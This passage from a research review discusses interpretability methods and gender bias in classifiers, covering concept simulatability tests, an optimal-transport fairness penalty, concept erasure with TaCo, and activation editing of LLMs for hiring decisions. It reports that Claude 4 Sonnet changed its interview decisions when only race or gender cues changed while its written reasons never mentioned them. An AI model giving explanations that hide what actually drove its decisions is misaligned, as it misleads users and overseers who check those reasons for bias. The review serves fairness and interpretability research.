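In September 2026, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, including Asher but not Loubes, followed up that suspicion in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*. They used ready-made classifiers whose activations could be negative, so they replaced NMF with Semi-NMF, a variant that allows this. The software came from an open-source library for explaining language models that Poché, Mullor and colleagues introduced in *Interpreto* (2025).

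Sparse autoencoders, ICA and Semi-NMF again did better than no explanation, and PCA and SVD were again near the bottom. But this time the sparse autoencoder came first, not Semi-NMF. The study did not include ordinary NMF, so it does not show whether NMF's first place in ConSim would hold.

When the simulators could see the class names, concept explanations typically added only one to three points to the scores of three of them and lowered those of the fourth, Llama-3.1-8B. On IMDB, all four gave the correct label more than 90% of the time when they had only the class names to go on. But they agreed with the classifier on only about half of the reviews, as one would expect if they were judging the reviews for themselves. Explicitly telling a simulator to imitate the classifier generally lowered its score.

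An example from Bios shows that the content of a method's explanations could have little effect on its score. The classifier had to choose between dentist, physician and surgeon. SVD's leading concept for "dentist" consisted of words such as "Scholarship", "Professor" and "Faculty", which counted against the class. The sparse autoencoder's leading concept included "D.D.S.", "Dentistry" and "teeth", which counted in favour of it. Most people would find the second concept far more informative, yet the two methods had the same average score on these occupations, 0.712.

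Poché and colleagues allow that simulators may sometimes use explanations. The gains were clearest on a dataset of easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, where a simulator has more trouble solving the task alone. The simulators were fairly small, with at most 15 billion parameters, and worked without a reasoning stage, so stronger models may behave differently.

ConSim's solution is to hide the class names, but this creates another problem. The group added a baseline in which each concept is the name of a class, so that the explanation for "Class_0" is "surgeon". This reveals what "Class_0" means, but not how the classifier recognises surgeons. When the names were hidden, the baseline beat every real method, scoring 2.2 points more than the sparse autoencoder and 13.8 more than no explanation. When the names were visible, it scored only 0.2 points more than no explanation.

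The same leak may have contributed to NMF's success in ConSim, since some NMF concepts identify an occupation almost as directly as its name. In a sample prompt from Poché and colleagues, one concept for the biographies consists of "attorneys", "attorney", "lawyers", "lawyer" and "counsel", and another begins with "nurses", "nurse" and "nursing".

A test with hidden labels would tend to favour explanations that identify the occupation over those that expose gender bias. A concept made up of "she" and "her" would be a weak clue to the meaning of "Class_0", even if the classifier relied on it.

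## Experiments that remove or penalise gender information

One way to stop a classifier from relying on "she" and "her" is to remove those words from the text. In *TaCo*, Jourdan, Béthune and colleagues (2023) measured how much gender information remains afterwards. They trained RoBERTa to predict gender instead of occupation from the Bios biographies, and it was right 99% of the time. When they changed every first name to Sam, neutralised the other gender indicators and trained it again, it was still right 90% of the time.

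Occupation explains only part of this. Always guessing the more common gender in each person's occupation would be right 62% of the time, so the rest of RoBERTa's accuracy must come from other wording.

The 90% figure is for a network whose task is to find gender. An occupation classifier may retain less gender information. According to Jourdan's thesis, a small network could identify gender from the activations of a RoBERTa occupation classifier 96% of the time. This fell to 79.8% when the classifier had been trained on neutralised texts.

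The Toulouse researchers tried two stronger remedies. One penalises a classifier during training for scoring women and men differently, and the other deletes gender information from its activations afterwards.

### A penalty on unequal scores

In *How Optimal Transport Can Tackle Gender Biases in Multi-Class Neural-Network Classifiers* (2023), Jourdan, Kaninku, Loubes and two colleagues added a penalty to the training loss. The penalty grows when women and men in the same occupation get different scores for that occupation. The method extends one for two-class networks that Risser, Loubes and two colleagues published in 2022.

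The added term is the square of the Wasserstein-2 distance, a measure from optimal transport. For surgeons, it pairs the female and male scores by rank, so that the median woman is compared with the median man, and averages the squared differences:

W₂² = ∫₀¹ (Q_w(t) − Q_m(t))² dt

Here Q_w(t) is the score that a share t of the female surgeons fall below, and Q_m(t) is the same for the men. Suppose three female surgeons have surgeon scores of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, and three male surgeons have 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. The differences by rank are 0.2, 0.3 and 0, so W₂² = (0.04 + 0.09 + 0) / 3 ≈ 0.043.

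Training then minimises the ordinary loss plus λ times this quantity for each penalised occupation. λ sets the balance between accuracy and equal scores, and the group chose 0.0001.

Each distance covers only people who really hold the occupation, as the TPR does. But it compares scores for that occupation alone, while the classifier outputs the occupation with the highest of 28 scores. A surgeon score of 0.4 leads to a prediction of "surgeon" if the next highest score is 0.3, but not if the physician score is 0.5. Women and men could therefore have the same distribution of surgeon scores and still have different TPRs. The group accepted this limitation because comparing all the scores jointly would need far more predictions at every training step.

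To choose where to apply the penalty, Jourdan and colleagues first trained five ordinary RoBERTa classifiers on Bios and looked for occupations with average TPR gaps of more than 10 points in either direction. They applied it to "surgeon", where the gap favoured men, and "model", where it favoured women. The gaps for DJs, dietitians and paralegals also exceeded the threshold. The group left these occupations out because the training data included fewer than 100 each of female DJs, male dietitians and male paralegals, and a penalty on so few people would have led the network to memorise them.

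They then trained five classifiers with the penalty and compared them with the first five and with classifiers trained on the neutralised "Camille" texts. For surgeons, neutralising shrank the TPR gap considerably and the penalty shrank it further. For models, neutralising did little, while the penalty cut the gap by almost half. With the penalty, accuracy was slightly lower than without it but clearly higher than with neutralised texts, and the gaps for other occupations did not noticeably widen.

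One training run took about 70 hours with the penalty and 36 without. A developer who follows the full procedure needs both runs, since the classifier trained without the penalty shows which occupations to penalise.

Sampling error is a smaller problem here than in the study of 200 classifiers. A test set of 20% of Bios includes about 400 female surgeons, so the standard error of the TPR gap is below 3 percentage points in each run. However, five runs give only a rough estimate of how much the gap varies from one run to another, whereas the group's study of metrics used 50 classifiers at each sample size.

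Relying on one metric is the more serious weakness. The group chose the occupations by TPR gap, designed the penalty to reduce that gap and judged success by it. When they neutralised the texts in the metric study, the TPR gap for surgeons shrank while the PP gap grew. A penalty that raises female surgeons' scores could have the same side effect, but the optimal-transport paper gives no PP gaps. Its suggestion that the method could help certify classifiers as unbiased is therefore premature, especially for "model", where about half the TPR gap remained.

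### Deleting concepts linked to gender

TaCo, short for Targeted Concept Erasure, is the most direct link between COCKATIEL and gender bias. Jourdan, Béthune, Picard, Risser and Asher developed it without Loubes. Concept erasure removes information about an attribute, such as gender, from a model's activations. Earlier methods, such as LEACE, hide the attribute from linear classifiers, which can only add up weighted activations, but a network with an extra layer can often still detect it.

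TaCo starts with a trained occupation classifier and collects its last-layer activations for biographies from all 28 occupations together. It splits these activations into 20 concepts, then calculates two total Sobol indices for each, which measure the concept's importance for the occupation output and for a second network that predicts gender from the same activations. The researchers delete concepts starting with those that matter most for gender relative to occupation. They then rebuild the activations from the remaining concepts and train a new final classifier on them, leaving the language model unchanged.

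For RoBERTa, Jourdan, Béthune and colleagues used COCKATIEL's occlusion step to interpret three of the concepts, numbered in order of deletion:

| Concept | Importance for gender | Importance for occupation | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 5% | Gender indicators such as "she" and "his" |
| 8 | 16% | 12% | Occupations with a large gender imbalance, such as dietitian and software engineer |
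| 19 | 12% | 33% | Professors |

The 5% for concept 1 is the group's closest measure of how much an occupation classifier relies on pronouns. It is an overall figure, so the reliance could be much greater for surgeons than for professors. Gender is also hard to isolate because, as concept 8 shows, words that identify a dietitian also suggest a woman.

Jourdan reports that deleting concept 1 alone reduced the accuracy of gender prediction from 96% to 82.3%, while occupation accuracy went from 86.4% to 86.3%. Deleting four concepts reduced gender accuracy to 79.4%, about the same as for the classifier trained on neutralised texts. Jourdan considers deleting 13 concepts the best compromise, because occupation accuracy starts to fall with the fourteenth.

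These concepts come from SVD rather than COCKATIEL's NMF. The group wanted concepts at right angles to one another, so that deleting one would not leave part of it in the others. They also tried PCA, which has the same property. When the loss of occupation accuracy was small, PCA erased gender slightly better than SVD in the TaCo paper, but SVD did slightly better in the thesis.

SVD and PCA differed more in readability. COCKATIEL produced recognisable themes for the SVD concepts but nothing coherent for PCA. This is a problem for a method whose main appeal is that people can see what it deletes, because PCA may be better at erasing gender information. The evidence that SVD concepts are readable is also thin, since it rests on a few concepts that the researchers chose and interpreted themselves. In ConSim, a simulator did worse with SVD explanations than with none, although its task was to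 predict a classifier's outputs rather than recognise pronouns.

### What remains after erasure

Jourdan, Béthune and colleagues argue that because TaCo destroys information instead of hiding it, "it is impossible for any model to recover it". This does not follow from the method, because concepts at right angles can still depend on each other. Suppose three biographies have coefficients of −1, 0 and 1 on one concept and 1, 0 and 1 on another. The two sets of coefficients are at right angles, because −1 × 1 + 0 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 0. But each coefficient in the second set is the square of the matching one in the first, so if the second concept were deleted, a network could still compute it exactly from the first.

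Gender would be recoverable even if the deleted concepts were not, because the retained concepts also carry it. Concept 19 has an importance of 12% for gender and is one of the last to be deleted. In an 18-concept version for DistilBERT, the final concept matters more for gender (17%) than the tenth (12%), but it is kept longer because it matters even more for occupation. After four concepts were deleted in RoBERTa, gender accuracy was still 17 points above the 62% achievable from occupation alone. The authors acknowledge in their limitations section that a concept can mix gender and occupation.

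Complete erasure would not be desirable here anyway. If the activations held no trace of gender, the classifier would have a GP gap of zero, which it could reach only by making errors. Loubes and colleagues acknowledge this by treating 62% as the floor.

The paper also doesn't measure whether TaCo makes the classifier fairer. It reports how accurately other networks predict gender and occupation, but no GP, TPR or PP gaps. Gender accuracy is a poor substitute for these gaps in small occupations. Female surgeons are 0.51% of the biographies, so a TPR gap of 16.5 points, as in De-Arteaga and colleagues' simple word model, corresponds to fewer than one biography in 1,000 and would barely change an average over the whole dataset.

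### Hiring with large language models

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, edited the activations of much larger language models and measured the effect on decisions. They took 111 real IT résumés, changed the names and pronouns to signal race and gender, and asked the models whether to interview each candidate.

The versions of each résumé were otherwise identical, so a fair model should select women and men for interview at the same rate. The right target for the GP gap is therefore zero, unlike in Bios. However, nobody knows which candidates deserved an interview, so the design cannot measure TPR or PP.

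With simple prompts, an instruction not to discriminate kept the gaps close to zero. When Karvonen and Marks added a description of a real employer, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates, gaps of up to 12 points appeared despite the instruction. The gaps consistently favoured women and Black candidates, and were generally smaller for gender than for race. The models' written reasons never mentioned race or gender, even for 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when only the demographic details changed. Asking the model to explain its decisions would therefore not have exposed the bias.

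For four open models, the researchers then averaged the activations for texts about women and for texts about men, and took the difference between the averages, after rescaling, as a gender direction u. They moved every activation v to the midpoint b along that direction:

v′ = v − (v · u − b)u

If the female average along u were 4 and the male average 2, the edit would set every activation to 3 along u. They did the same for race, at every layer. The remaining gaps were usually under 1 point and always under 2.5. The directions came from synthetic decision scenarios, yet the edit worked on real résumés. It also reduced racial bias when the only clue to race was membership of a college's alumni network, but they did not run an equivalent test for gender.

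The edit also lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by between 0.1 and 3.7 points. With the realistic prompts, it raised the share of candidates accepted by the smallest model, Gemma-3 12B, from 53.5% to 67%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such shifts mainly to the correction of bias. But closing a 12-point gap between two equal groups by raising the lower one would lift the average by only 6 points, so the edit seems to have made this model more lenient overall.

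Whether removing names is enough depends on what else differs between the résumés. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) gave five models Japanese-style résumés under male and female names. Résumés with female names scored 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale, and telling the models to ignore gender made no significant difference. Removing the names eliminated nearly all of the effect, but the names were the only difference between the male and female versions.

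Real résumés, like the biographies, contain other clues to gender. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) left out names but added hobbies, activities, volunteering and languages. All 18 models they tested could infer gender, with F1 scores from 0.911 to 0.980. These scores are similar to RoBERTa's 90% on neutralised biographies, but the researchers had deliberately chosen stereotypical clues, such as baking for women and building computers for men.

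The direction of the bias is less consistent across studies. In Bios, classifiers tended to miss people of whichever gender was the minority in an occupation. Karvonen and Marks found a preference for women, as did Hoffstedde and colleagues, whereas Tan and colleagues found that the models favoured clues associated with Chinese and Caucasian men. The wording of the job advertisement may also matter. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, found that assertive language such as "competitive" and "decisive" lowered the scores six small models gave women, though in their main comparison the assertive advertisements were also for different jobs.
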